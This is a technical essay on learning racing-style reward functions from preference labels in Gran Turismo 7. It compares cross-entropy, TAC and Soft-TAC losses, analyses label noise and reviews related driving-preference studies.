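The difficulty with regret is that $V^*$ depends on the weights the program is trying to find. Each new set of candidate weights has its own best policy, so the program would have to train a new agent for every set it tries. Knox and colleagues avoid this by training a set of policies in advance and recording the feature totals each can expect from any state. For new weights, they use the best result in the set as an approximation. Muslimani and colleagues list this reliance on a fixed set of policies as a limitation. (The agents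 that produced the labelled races could perhaps serve as the set.)

The delivery experiment is also weaker evidence about style than about goals, because its participants knew the reward function and had practised the task. Nobody gave the racing experts a reward function for aggression, and someone who finds one race more aggressive than another may not know what optimal aggressive driving would be.

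A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers the case where people judge by regret but a program fits their answers as if they judged by summed reward. The fitted function then estimates how much worse each action is than the best one available, but the program treats it as a reward.

### Named features or a neural network

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only a return for each drive, so a neural network can replace the weighted sum. The network takes the raw state and action at each step and outputs a reward, so nobody has to choose features. It is trained with the same cross-entropy loss.

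Muslimani and colleagues used both kinds. In Gran Turismo 7, they fitted two weights to 118 labels. For the simulated robots Hopper and Reacher, they used groups of three networks, each with more than 32,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and an average of 5,700 and 9,900 labels per person, respectively. Those labels came from only 113 to 159 ratings per person, so human effort differed much less than the number of labels. The racing data still probably could not support a network of this size, because the 21 rankings contain at most 89 bits of information, which is plenty for two weights but very little for 32,000.

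Even with the larger datasets, the networks did not come close to the true reward. In Hopper, policies trained on networks fitted with cross-entropy earned an average of 991, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward. The study didn't test a linear reward in Hopper, so these results don't show whether one would have done better.

A network also has to learn how much each step contributes to the reward, even though a three-lap race has about 8,000 steps and each label covers all of them at once. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that comparisons determine only the order of the clips, not the reward at each step, and gives this as one argument for also collecting reasons.

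A linear reward is far easier to read. If the fitted collision penalty is zero, an engineer can see before spending days on training that the agent will lose no reward for contact. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defends linear rewards for this reason and because they are simple to fit. The argument allows for curved relationships as long as the features contain them, as the squared speed in the Gran Turismo collision feature does.

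Shi and Knox use each label to rule out part of the space of possible weights. In the two-race example, "A is more aggressive" means that twice the overtaking weight must exceed 1.5 times the collision penalty, so the label rules out every penalty above 1.33 times the overtaking weight. If the program constructs hypothetical drives so that each answer removes about half of the remaining space, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. However, the method assumes every answer is correct, so a single mistake can permanently rule out the true weights.

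The greater danger with a network is that it may learn to reward something that merely accompanies the style. An aggressive agent may overtake the field early and spend much of the race with no other car nearby. A network trained on a few dozen such races could learn to reward an empty road. A new agent that starts last can find an empty road most easily by hanging back, so a reward meant to be aggressive would produce an extremely timid driver. Named features reduce this risk by limiting what the reward can depend on, but the fit can still credit a named feature with the effect of something else, as with the excursions onto the grass.

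### Adding a learned part to a hand-made reward

A compromise is to keep the named features and use a network to add what they miss. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, on a simulated three-lane road where another car moved from the right lane into the middle one. Their reward had four hand-made features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding the other car. A small network with 100 hidden units computed a fifth from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

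Fifteen people with driving licences each answered 100 comparisons, chosen based on their earlier answers. The researchers used 70 to train that person's network and 30 to select the best of 40 training runs. They then tested the rewards on another 75 pairs, which were the same for everyone. The fifth feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2% (only one or two pairs) and 21%. For the other person, the hand-made features alone already gave more accurate predictions than they did for anyone else, which suggests that they left little for the network to improve.

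Katz and colleagues could partly interpret the learned feature by plotting it. For one participant, it favoured driving straight, keeping away from the other car and travelling just to its left. It did not distinguish between being ahead of the other car and being behind it, because the network received only the distance. When the researchers added an input showing whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the same person's feature favoured being in front. Using a network avoids having to choose features, but someone still has to choose its inputs, and here the original inputs missed a preference that is important for a style such as aggressive driving.

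With the hand-made features, the drives that each reward ranked highest were almost identical for everyone except one participant, who had often chosen drives that went backwards. These top-ranked drives varied more with the fifth feature. That doesn't establish personal style, because networks trained on 70 answers each would differ somewhat by chance, and Katz and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they preferred their own drive. They also warn that a reward made only of learned features might need too much data to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training answers).

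More recent work has extended the compromise. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a complete reward and use preferences to train a network that adds a correction at each step:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a))$$

The starting reward $r_0$ can be a hand-made weighted sum, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. It stays fixed, and the correction $r'$ was limited to values between -1 and 1 in the main experiments. On simulated robot tasks, all three versions clearly outperformed PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward with a network. Keeping the starting reward fixed also seems to matter: on a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations plateaued at a 20% success rate, while adding a correction to the same reward reached 100%.

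A similar design would suit Gran Turismo 7, where an agent already learns to race from a hand-set reward and a correction could cover behavior such as crowding a rival without touching it. But in the main robot experiments, a script labeled the clips by comparing them on the task's true reward. Aggressive driving has no such reward, so people would have to label the clips, and the correction would have to be learned from far fewer labels.

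## Fitting a reward by agreement in ranking

Cross-entropy scores a reward function by the probability it gives to each preference label. A simpler measure counts the pairs that the reward function ranks the same way as the labeller. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) turns that count into a score from -1, when the reward function reverses every label, to 1, when it agrees with all of them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced TAC so that people could check a reward function without first training an agent on it.

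### Counting agreements

To compute TAC, a program works out the returns of both drives in every labelled pair and compares their order with the label. If $P$ pairs agree and $Q$ disagree, then

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward and $Y_0$ those that tie only in the labeller's judgement. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 for comparing two rankings. Without ties, the bottom is just the number of pairs. For five pairs with one disagreement, TAC is $(4-1)/5 = 0.6$, so a score of 0.6 means 80% agreement, and a score of 0 means 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on average. If the reward gave equal returns to the fifth pair instead of reversing it, TAC would be $4/\sqrt{5 \times 4} \approx 0.89$.

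In the 2025 paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of -50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the other time has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward ranks the other five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its TAC is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. TAC counts every disagreement equally, however serious, so the score looks respectable even though the reward ranks a one in ten chance of a crash above staying parked.

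TAC depends only on order, so multiplying every reward weight by ten does not change it. This is sensible for a measure of agreement, since the best policy stays the same too. But it means TAC cannot determine how large a weight should be, which matters for style when the other weights are fixed.

Muslimani and colleagues first tried TAC on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for a small grid game about finding food and water. They also had the researchers' ranking of 12 trajectories, based on the game's own score. With TAC, participants chose the reward that trained the better agent 93% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw only the reward functions.

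### Tuning eight weights by hand

Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two finished ones, so for the 2026 paper Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander from scratch. The features included distance to the landing pad, speed, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely. Participants watched 15 of the 148 pairs that one of the researchers had labelled. They could then enter weights, see the return for each drive, and adjust the weights as often as they liked. Six of the 11 also saw the TAC score.

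The researchers trained agents on each person's final reward and measured how often the lander came down safely on the pad. They also asked participants to rate how demanding the work had been from 1 to 7.

| | With TAC | Without TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Success of each person's reward | 0.00, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.99 |
| Average success | 0.63 | 0.20 |
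| Average workload | 2.81 | 4.07 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 49.6 |

The difference in success is large, but the sample is very small. One person accounts for all of the success without TAC, and a second such person would have doubled that group's average to 0.40. Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042. Recalculating it from the individual results shows that the test was one-sided, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a difference in workload is stronger, with a p-value of 0.018 one-sided and about 0.04 two-sided.

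The individual results also show that a higher TAC doesn't guarantee a better agent. One participant gave a weight of 1,000 to landing safely and zero to everything else. This reward had a TAC of 0.73, but its agents landed on the pad only 17% of the time. Another participant's reward had a TAC of 0.62, and its agents always landed on the pad. The first reward describes success well, but an agent can't learn from it until it has landed. TAC measures how a reward ranks finished drives, but an agent also needs a reward that helps it improve before it succeeds.

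### From a count to a loss

Even with TAC, people needed an average of 44 adjustments, so Muslimani and colleagues next had a program maximise TAC directly. Let the label $y$ be 1 if the labeller preferred the first drive and -1 if they preferred the second, and let $\Delta G$ be the first drive's return minus the second's. Without ties,

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\text{sign}(\Delta G_i)$$

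A program that improves weights in small steps can't use this formula. The score jumps when a pair changes order, but a small change in a weight usually leaves every sign the same, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the next step.

Soft-TAC replaces the sign with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that also runs from -1 to 1:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G_i), \qquad L = 1 - \text{Soft-TAC}$$

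The number $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The smoothing idea comes from *DiffKendall* (Zheng, Zhang and Huang, 2023), which used it to recognise images from very few examples. *DiffKendall* compares two lists of continuous values, so it has to smooth both rankings. Preference labels are already 1 or -1, so Soft-TAC smooths only the reward's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in their experiments. A correctly ranked pair then contributes 0.10 if the returns differ by 0.1, 0.76 if they differ by 1, and 0.995 if they differ by 3. So Soft-TAC, unlike TAC, depends on the size of the weights. If a reward ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its weights raises Soft-TAC but leaves TAC at 1.

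Soft-TAC is more closely related to cross-entropy than it looks. If $z = y\,\Delta G$ is the preferred drive's lead in return, then with $\alpha = 1$ the loss for one label is

$$1 - \tanh(z) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{2z}}$$

The right-hand side is twice the Bradley–Terry probability of the opposite choice, computed with all returns doubled. The Soft-TAC loss on any one label therefore cannot exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a probability, so its loss can grow without limit as a prediction gets worse.

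### How hard a contradicted label pulls

As before, a label's pull on a weight is the slope of the loss times the difference in the feature. The slopes of the two losses are

$$\text{cross-entropy: } \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad \text{Soft-TAC: } 1 - \tanh^2(z)$$

A negative lead $z$ means that the reward contradicts the label.

| Lead of the preferred drive | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under Soft-TAC |
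|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0.993 | 0.0002 |
| -2 | 0.881 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

Cross-entropy gives the most influence to the labels that the reward contradicts most confidently. Soft-TAC gives those labels very little influence and gives the most to pairs to which the reward gives similar scores. This is an advantage if the confidently contradicted labels are mistakes.

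But early in training, a confident contradiction may mean that the weights are bad. They start at random values, which can contradict many correct labels by a wide margin. Soft-TAC then provides almost no gradient to correct the weights, and the fit can get stuck because Soft-TAC, unlike cross-entropy on a weighted sum, isn't convex.

### Four correct labels and one mistake

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the difference with five items whose single feature has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reward is the feature times one weight, $w$. Four labels compare neighbours and correctly prefer the higher value. The fifth compares 2 with 4 and wrongly prefers 2. (The paper defines the signs of its labels inconsistently, but it states that the higher value wins in every comparison except one.)

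Under cross-entropy, the four correct labels pull $w$ up and the mistake pulls it down, twice as hard for its slope because its items are two units apart. The pulls balance when

$$\frac{4}{1 + e^{w}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-2w}}$$

which gives $w \approx 0.53$. At that point each correct label pulls with a strength of 0.37 and the mistake with 1.48, close to the values that Muslimani and colleagues observed in training.

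For Soft-TAC, the sum over the five labels is

$$4\tanh(w) - \tanh(2w)$$

Muslimani and colleagues don't analyse this formula, but its slope is $4\,(1-\tanh^2 w) - 2\,(1-\tanh^2 2w)$. For every positive $w$, the second bracket is smaller than the first, so the slope is positive. The sum therefore keeps rising towards 3 as $w$ grows, and no finite weight maximises it. In the paper's run, $w$ had reached about 2.3 when training ended after 40 passes through the data, and more passes would have taken it higher.

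Under the stopping rule of the main experiments, if TAC and accuracy stayed the same, the loss had to fall by more than 0.0001 to count as an improvement. In the toy case, once $w$ is above about 4.8, the loss can't fall by that much in total. The final weight would therefore depend on this threshold, the limit of 50 passes without improvement and the learning rate, none of which reflects what the labeller wanted.

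In this example, the mistake affects only the size of the weight. Weights of 0.53 and 2.3 rank all five pairs identically, and both have a TAC of 0.6. The smaller weight also usefully reflects the inconsistency in the labels, because it gives each correct label a probability of only 63%. Muslimani and colleagues nevertheless present the example as evidence that cross-entropy handles mistakes badly.

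The case for Soft-TAC is stronger if the items in the mistaken pair are six units apart instead of two. Cross-entropy then settles at $w \approx -0.10$, which fits the one wrong label but ranks all four correctly labeled pairs the wrong way. Soft-TAC avoids this only if gradient descent starts with $w$ above about 0.11, in which case the weight grows and fits the four correct labels. From any lower start, the weight gets stuck at about -0.11 and makes the same four errors as cross-entropy.

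### A theorem about perfect agreement

Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems about Soft-TAC. According to one, as $\alpha$ tends to infinity, a reward minimises the Soft-TAC loss exactly when it agrees with every label. This theorem assumes that the labels contain no mistakes or cycles, and that at least one reward the program can express ranks every labelled pair correctly.

This result is modest, because it reduces to the fact that a reward has a perfect score exactly when it makes no errors. As $\alpha$ grows, tanh approaches the sign function, and Soft-TAC therefore approaches TAC.

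With $\alpha = 1$, as in the experiments, the conclusion can be false. Suppose there are two labels and the program may adjust only one weight, $w$. The preferred drive leads by $0.1(1-w)$ in the first pair and by $w$ in the second, so any $w$ between 0 and 1 ranks both pairs correctly. But Soft-TAC is highest at $w \approx 1.82$, where the preferred drive is slightly behind in the first pair and well ahead in the second. Cross-entropy also misranks the first pair, with its optimum at $w \approx 2.85$. The same kind of error could also occur in the Gran Turismo 7 fits, where most weights are fixed.

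### A theorem about mistakes

The more interesting theorem shows that, as $\alpha$ tends to infinity, the reward that minimises the expected loss is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones. The chance that a label is wrong, $\eta$, can differ from pair to pair, as long as it is always below one half. The proof relies on *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017), which shows when a loss has this property.

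The key is symmetry. Whatever the reward predicts for a pair, the Soft-TAC losses for the two possible labels add up to 2. If the loss for the correct label is $\ell$, the loss for the wrong one is $2 - \ell$, and the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(2-\ell) = 2\eta + (1-2\eta)\,\ell$$

Mistakes add a constant to the expected loss that doesn't depend on the weights, and they reduce the pair's influence. At a 10% error rate, the pair keeps 80% of its influence, and at 40% it keeps 20%. If the error rate $\eta$ is the same for every pair, all pairs lose the same share of their influence and the best reward stays the best. Cross-entropy lacks this property because the sum of its losses for the two possible labels increases with the size of the predicted difference in return.

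When $\eta$ varies, some pairs lose more influence than others. If one reward has zero loss on every clean label, it still has the lowest total loss however the pairs are weighted. But if every reward gets some pairs wrong, changing the pairs' influence can change which reward has the lowest total loss. The theorem therefore requires a reward that matches every clean label.

That is difficult for a reward for aggressive driving with only two adjustable weights, because the experts may also have been reacting to excursions onto the grass. Even in Lunar Lander, where the program could adjust all eight weights, the best fitted reward had a TAC of 0.88, which means that it contradicted about 6% of the labels. The TAC doesn't show whether those labels were mistakes or the features were unable to represent what the labeller wanted.

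With $\alpha = 1$, the loss doesn't reach zero even for a reward that ranks everything correctly. Ghosh and colleagues warn that sigmoid-shaped losses can have this problem, and they give a weaker guarantee for such cases. If the lowest possible loss on clean labels is $\rho$ and the highest error rate is $\eta_{\max}$, the reward learned from noisy labels has a clean loss of at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1 - 2\eta_{\max}}$$

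For $\rho = 0.2$ and a highest error rate of 25%, the limit is 0.4. If the experts get the hardest pairs wrong 40% of the time, the limit rises to 1.0, which is also the loss of a reward that gives every drive the same return. The guarantee is then useless, though the actual loss may be much lower.

Both versions of the guarantee also concern the expected loss over an unlimited supply of labels, but the racing experts supplied 118 labels, and their mistakes are not independent.

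### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, a separate group (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied several symmetric losses, including the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$, which has the same shape as the Soft-TAC loss. In one experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that tended to favor the larger digit. They flipped some of the labels at random and measured how often the trained network gave the larger digit the higher reward.

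| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid loss | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |

The sigmoid loss's advantage is considerable, but it was smaller when Nishimori and colleagues trained language models on preferences between answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, a judge model chose the answers of the model trained with the sigmoid loss over reference answers 82.1% of the time on one dataset and 60.7% on another. For the standard method, which uses the cross-entropy loss, the figures were 79.6% and 55.5%.

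These results probably apply better to neural networks than to the racing rewards. A large network can memorise wrong labels, especially when trained with cross-entropy, while a reward with two adjustable weights can memorise very little. The label flips were also equally likely for every pair, whereas people make more mistakes on close pairs. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

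They also prove that symmetric losses can recover the order of the rewards but not their size. If people prefer drive A to drive B 73% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model is right, cross-entropy fits a difference of 1 between their returns, whereas a symmetric loss only pushes A's return further above B's.

### When the contradicted label is right

All of this assumes that each pair has a correct label and that the others are errors. For driving style that is doubtful.

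Suppose three experts judge the same kind of pair. Two consider any contact aggressive, while the third cares only about deliberate blocking. If the third expert disagrees with the other two, a third of the labels go the other way. Because that is less than half, the third expert's view counts as noise under the theorem about mistakes, and the program is guaranteed to learn the majority's reward as if the third expert had never answered. Training with cross-entropy would push the reward toward a compromise, which might suit nobody. Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling several experts to future work.

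Ignoring contradicted labels can also hide a rare situation that the reward can't describe. Timid drivers have few collisions in most races, so a timid reward gets a high collision penalty. But in a few races, a careful driver might be hit hard from behind. An expert would still call these drives timid, and the reward would contradict the label by a wide margin. Under Soft-TAC, these few labels would have almost no effect. Under cross-entropy, they would push the fit strongly towards a lower penalty for all contact, which is also wrong. The right solution is to add a feature that records who caused the collision. With either loss, engineers can find such cases by watching the pairs whose labels the fitted reward contradicts by the widest margin.

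Even the toy example contains this ambiguity. Its labels rank 4 above 3, 3 above 2, and 2 above 4. This is a cycle, so at least one label must be wrong, but the labels alone don't show which. The label ranking 2 above 4 is the mistake only because the reward must rise or fall steadily with the feature. If the labeller likes more of the feature only up to a point, the true order from best to worst could be 3, 2, 4, and the mistake would be the label ranking 4 above 3.

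### Results outside racing

Muslimani and colleagues compared the two losses on three tasks outside racing, all using labels based on human judgements. For Lunar Lander, they used each loss to fit ten rewards to the 148 labels. For the simulated robots Reacher and Hopper, they trained separate neural networks for each person who rated the videos.

| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's own reward | p-value, Soft-TAC against cross-entropy |
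|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Lunar Lander, safe landings elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.00 | not given | 0.08 |
| Reacher, average return | -23.3 | -30.6 | -3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, average return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 | 0.40 |

Soft-TAC has the higher average in every row, but none of the differences is significant, even though these p-values are also one-sided. The difference in Reacher is closest to significance. Soft-TAC did better there for six of the seven people, although one of them accounts for more than half of the total improvement. In Hopper, it did better for three of six people.

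In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC did significantly better than rewards that participants had tuned by hand without TAC (p = 0.04), and about as well as those tuned by hand with it. Learning the weights can therefore replace a lot of tedious tuning, but someone has to label 148 pairs.

The default Lunar Lander reward led to a landing on the pad every time, yet its TAC is only 0.62, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 for the fitted rewards. This may be partly because many labels have little to do with learning to land. When both landers failed, for example, the labeller preferred a quick crash to a long hover followed by a crash, because the quick crash used less fuel. Ranking such failures correctly can raise a reward's TAC without making it easier for an agent to land.

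## What comparisons cannot settle about a style

A preference label ranks two drives, but it doesn't show how much better one is than the other, what the labeller was reacting to, or whether the labeller would want either. Better questions can provide some of this information, but more labels of the same kind usually can't.

### How strong the style should be

The problem is clearest for fast driving, because the program fitted only the weight on progress, using labels from a clock. Muslimani and colleagues ran the fit six times with each loss function.

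| Loss | Progress weights | TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 3.94, 7.23, 7.62, 7.98, 8.18, 8.20 | 0.97 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.47, 0.47, 0.47, 0.48, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.965 |

A TAC of 0.97 means a reward contradicts about 21 of the 1,429 labels, and 0.965 means about 25. The Soft-TAC weights are on average fifteen times as large, but they agree with only about four more labels, or perhaps none, given the rounding. Agents trained on the larger weights still lapped Sarthe about seven seconds faster.

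The size of the progress weight matters because the program left all the other weights at their hand-set values. Let $\Delta\Phi$ be the preferred drive's lead in total progress and $\Delta F$ its lead on all the fixed terms together. Its lead in return is then

$$\Delta G = w\,\Delta\Phi + \Delta F$$

and each label can only set a limit on $w$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred drive made 20 more progress but lost 12 more to penalties. The reward agrees with the label if $20w - 12 > 0$, so $w$ must be above 0.6. In another pair, the preferred drive made 5 less progress and lost 50 less to penalties, so $w$ must be below 10. Weights of 0.7 and 7 both satisfy both labels. But now suppose an agent can take a line through a corner that gains 2 metres and costs a penalty of 3. At a weight of 0.7 the line earns 1.4 and isn't worth the penalty, while at a weight of 7 it earns 14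 and easily is.

Soft actor-critic training algorithms also give the agent a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. Muslimani and colleagues fixed the coefficient of that bonus at 0.01 in Gran Turismo 7, so the bonus influences the agent much less when the progress weight is 7 than when it is 0.5.

The labels therefore allowed a wide range of weights, and the loss and the stopping rule largely determined where in that range each fit ended. Under cross-entropy, the weight settled near 0.5, where the pull of the contradicted labels cancelled that of the others. Because a clock produced the labels without error, the contradicted ones must be pairs that this reward can't rank correctly. The weight of 0.5 reflects that limitation, not how fast anyone wanted the car to go. With human labels, the balance would at least partly reflect how consistent the person was.

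Under Soft-TAC, the weight probably kept rising until the stopping rule ended the fit, as in the toy calculation. That would explain why six fits to the same labels produced weights ranging from 3.94 to 8.20.

For fast driving the large weights did no harm, since nobody wanted a slower car. Aggression is different, because past some point the stewards will object. Every label for the aggressive reward favours the more aggressive race, so no label can mark a race as too aggressive. (The aggressive fits did differ more in agreement, with a TAC of 0.77 under Soft-TAC and 0.56 to 0.69 under cross-entropy, so those labels give some support to the weights fitted with Soft-TAC.)

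Asking labellers how much more aggressive one race is than another, as in Bıyık's scaled comparisons, solves only part of the problem, because they answer in their own units rather than in metres of progress. A label for "too aggressive" would supply the missing upper limit. The engineers could also train agents at several strengths and let the experts choose, but each policy took about 2,200 epochs of 6,000 training updates, so five candidate strengths would need five runs of about 13 million updates each.

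### What the labeller was reacting to

An expert who ranks a race as more aggressive may have been reacting to a late dive, a bump or a cut corner. The fit can separate such reasons only if they vary separately in the labelled races. Suppose that whenever two races differ in their overtaking totals, they differ by twice as much in their collision totals. With an overtaking weight $w_o$ and a collision penalty $w_c$, these two terms contribute

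$$w_o\,\Delta\Phi_o - w_c\,(2\,\Delta\Phi_o) = (w_o - 2w_c)\,\Delta\Phi_o$$

to the difference in return. An overtaking weight of 3 with a collision penalty of 1 gives exactly the same result as an overtaking weight of 1 with no penalty. No number of such labels can distinguish the two rewards, but only the first gives an agent a reason to avoid a hard hit.

Some reasons, such as leaving the track, have no adjustable weight. The aggressive agents trained with Soft-TAC nevertheless left the track about twice as often as the default agents, presumably because they raced harder. This happened to fit the team's definition of aggressive driving, but if the experts had wanted a driver who races hard and stays on the track, the program couldn't have adjusted the off-track penalty to produce one.

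A worse problem with the timid rewards is that they contradict almost two thirds of their own training labels. All twelve fits have a negative TAC, between -0.32 and -0.24. All twelve also set the overtaking weight to zero, the lowest value the program allowed. A negative weight might have helped, as might a feature for the distance to other cars, since the team defines timid driving as keeping a distance.

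*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a hand-made score can be from human taste in a different task, training a drone to fly continuous loops. The score rewarded speed along a target circle and penalized jerky commands and straying from the circle's plane. One person compared 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second clips. Excluding 76 ties, the score agreed with that person on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), a TAC of about 0.2. The same person had designed the score, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the gap.

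Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to score step by step. This is plausible, but the 60.7% agreement may understate how well the score matches the person's taste in general. The program selected many of the pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to be closely matched. The study doesn't report how often the person would have repeated an answer, and inconsistent answers lower the agreement of even a perfect score. The labels were still good enough to train a drone to fly the loops in simulation and in reality, after less than five hours of labelling and training.

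A labeller also can't react to what the video doesn't show. Merk and colleagues note that viewers see the drone's path but not its rotation rates or energy use, and that their judgement depends on the viewpoint. Similarly, someone watching a race can't see brake pressure.

Basu and colleagues added feature questions to comparisons, but these questions can't reveal a feature that the reward lacks. Another option is to change one thing at a time. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a set of test scenes for driving models, pairs each scene with a copy that keeps the obstacle and the road but removes the background vehicles. If a model's answer changes, the model was relying on the traffic. A racing simulator could produce the same dive with and without contact. If an expert found both equally aggressive, contact wasn't the reason the dive seemed aggressive. This would be harder with a whole race, because changing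 one event would also change what followed.

### Describing a style and wanting it

The Gran Turismo experts judged which race was more aggressive, not which they preferred, and an expert who hated aggressive racing could have done this just as well. Such labels can be used to train a car to drive aggressively, but they don't show who would want it to.

Some comparison questions let the labeller decide what makes one drive better than another. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) had 21 people choose the preferable of two drives in each of seven traffic scenarios and encouraged them to use their own judgement. One person may take "preferable" to mean safest and another to mean quickest, and their labels would not show which meaning each had used.

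*STAGE* starts from the assumption that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier test of that assumption in a driving simulator, run by some of the researchers who worked on the feature questions. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile route. On a later day, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowledge, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make people's own drives harder to recognise. They calculated how defensive each drive was from measurements such as the distance to the car in front.

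On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but they believed they were choosing their own. In each of the four tests, 80 to 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to theirs, while 46 to 67% failed to identify their own style correctly. The defensiveness of the preferred style correlated strongly with that of the style people thought was theirs (0.86), which correlated much less with how defensively they had actually driven (0.40). While watching a replay of their own driving, one participant remarked that the car had left more room than they would have.

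The statistical test treats several ratings from each of only 15 people as separate observations, which probably makes the p-value too small. The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tests, and in one of the others people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. People may also call a ride their own because they liked it, which could explain the high correlation. Still, the study is a good reason not to choose a passenger's style from their driving record or self-description.

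Even when passengers are asked directly, their preferences can depend on trust as well as taste. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) showed people pairs of legal drives along the same route. In one pair, one car waits behind a slow vehicle, while the other overtakes it and gets further in the same time. Someone who enjoys brisk driving may still choose the car that waits because they doubt that the other can get back into its lane safely. A program would infer from that choice that they dislike overtaking, and the car would remain timid even after they had learned to trust it.

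*Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, a simulator study by Sajednia, Akash and colleagues of cars that drive under human supervision, likewise treats the preferred style as dependent on trust and the scenario. Asking about trust separately, and collecting new labels once people have some experience of the car, would help to separate their trust in the car from their preferred style.

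A car's resemblance to its rider may matter more for some personality traits than for others. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* describes a study in which riders who scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability felt least safe when the car scored lower on those traits. Extroversion and openness to experience made no difference. The researchers concluded that cars should be agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, which is different from matching each car's personality to its rider's.

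### Disagreement between labellers

Muslimani and colleagues don't report whether two experts ever ranked the same races. Merk and colleagues used one annotator and leave agreement between annotators to future work. Studies of road driving give some idea of how much people differ, but none measures disagreement about racing.

For *CoLT-Drive*, three people each listed every acceptable response to a driving scene. Their lists were identical for 78.5% of 1,768 scenes. This is a strict measure, because one extra response on one list counts as disagreement. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where a driver might reasonably carry on cautiously, steer around the hazard or stop. The choice between reasonable responses is largely a matter of style, so some of this disagreement may be what a style label should record.

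*DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving, labels one-minute stretches for behaviour such as hard braking and close following by applying cut-offs to the measurements. A human auditor checked 240 labels, was unsure about 12 and agreed with 93.0% of the rest. Agreement was 100% for slowing down before a curve but 84% for keeping a large gap to the car in front, which *DriveDNA* calls the most subjective judgement. The auditor confirmed 21 of the 30 large-gap labels, rejected 4 and was unsure about 5, so agreement was 70% with the unsure votes included. Because the auditor was checking existing labels, two people labelling from scratch might agree less.

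Some disagreement between raters comes from poor recordings. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) had three people rate automatic emergency braking events. All three gave the same rating in over two thirds of cases. They saw only boxes moving on a map, without the driver's view, which the paper gives as a likely cause of disagreement besides subjectivity. Better videos could reduce this disagreement.

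Removing pairs with no clear winner can discard evidence about style. *DriveCritic* (2025) is a set of paired drives whose test labels a single expert checked. *DriveJudge* (2026) found that many of these pairs had no clear winner and removed them, on the grounds that a forced choice adds noise. In its example, one car creeps forward and the other stays still, and both are safe. Removing such pairs makes sense for a test of driving quality but would be a mistake for a test of style, because creeping forward instead of waiting is the kind of behavior that separates an assertive driver from a timid one.

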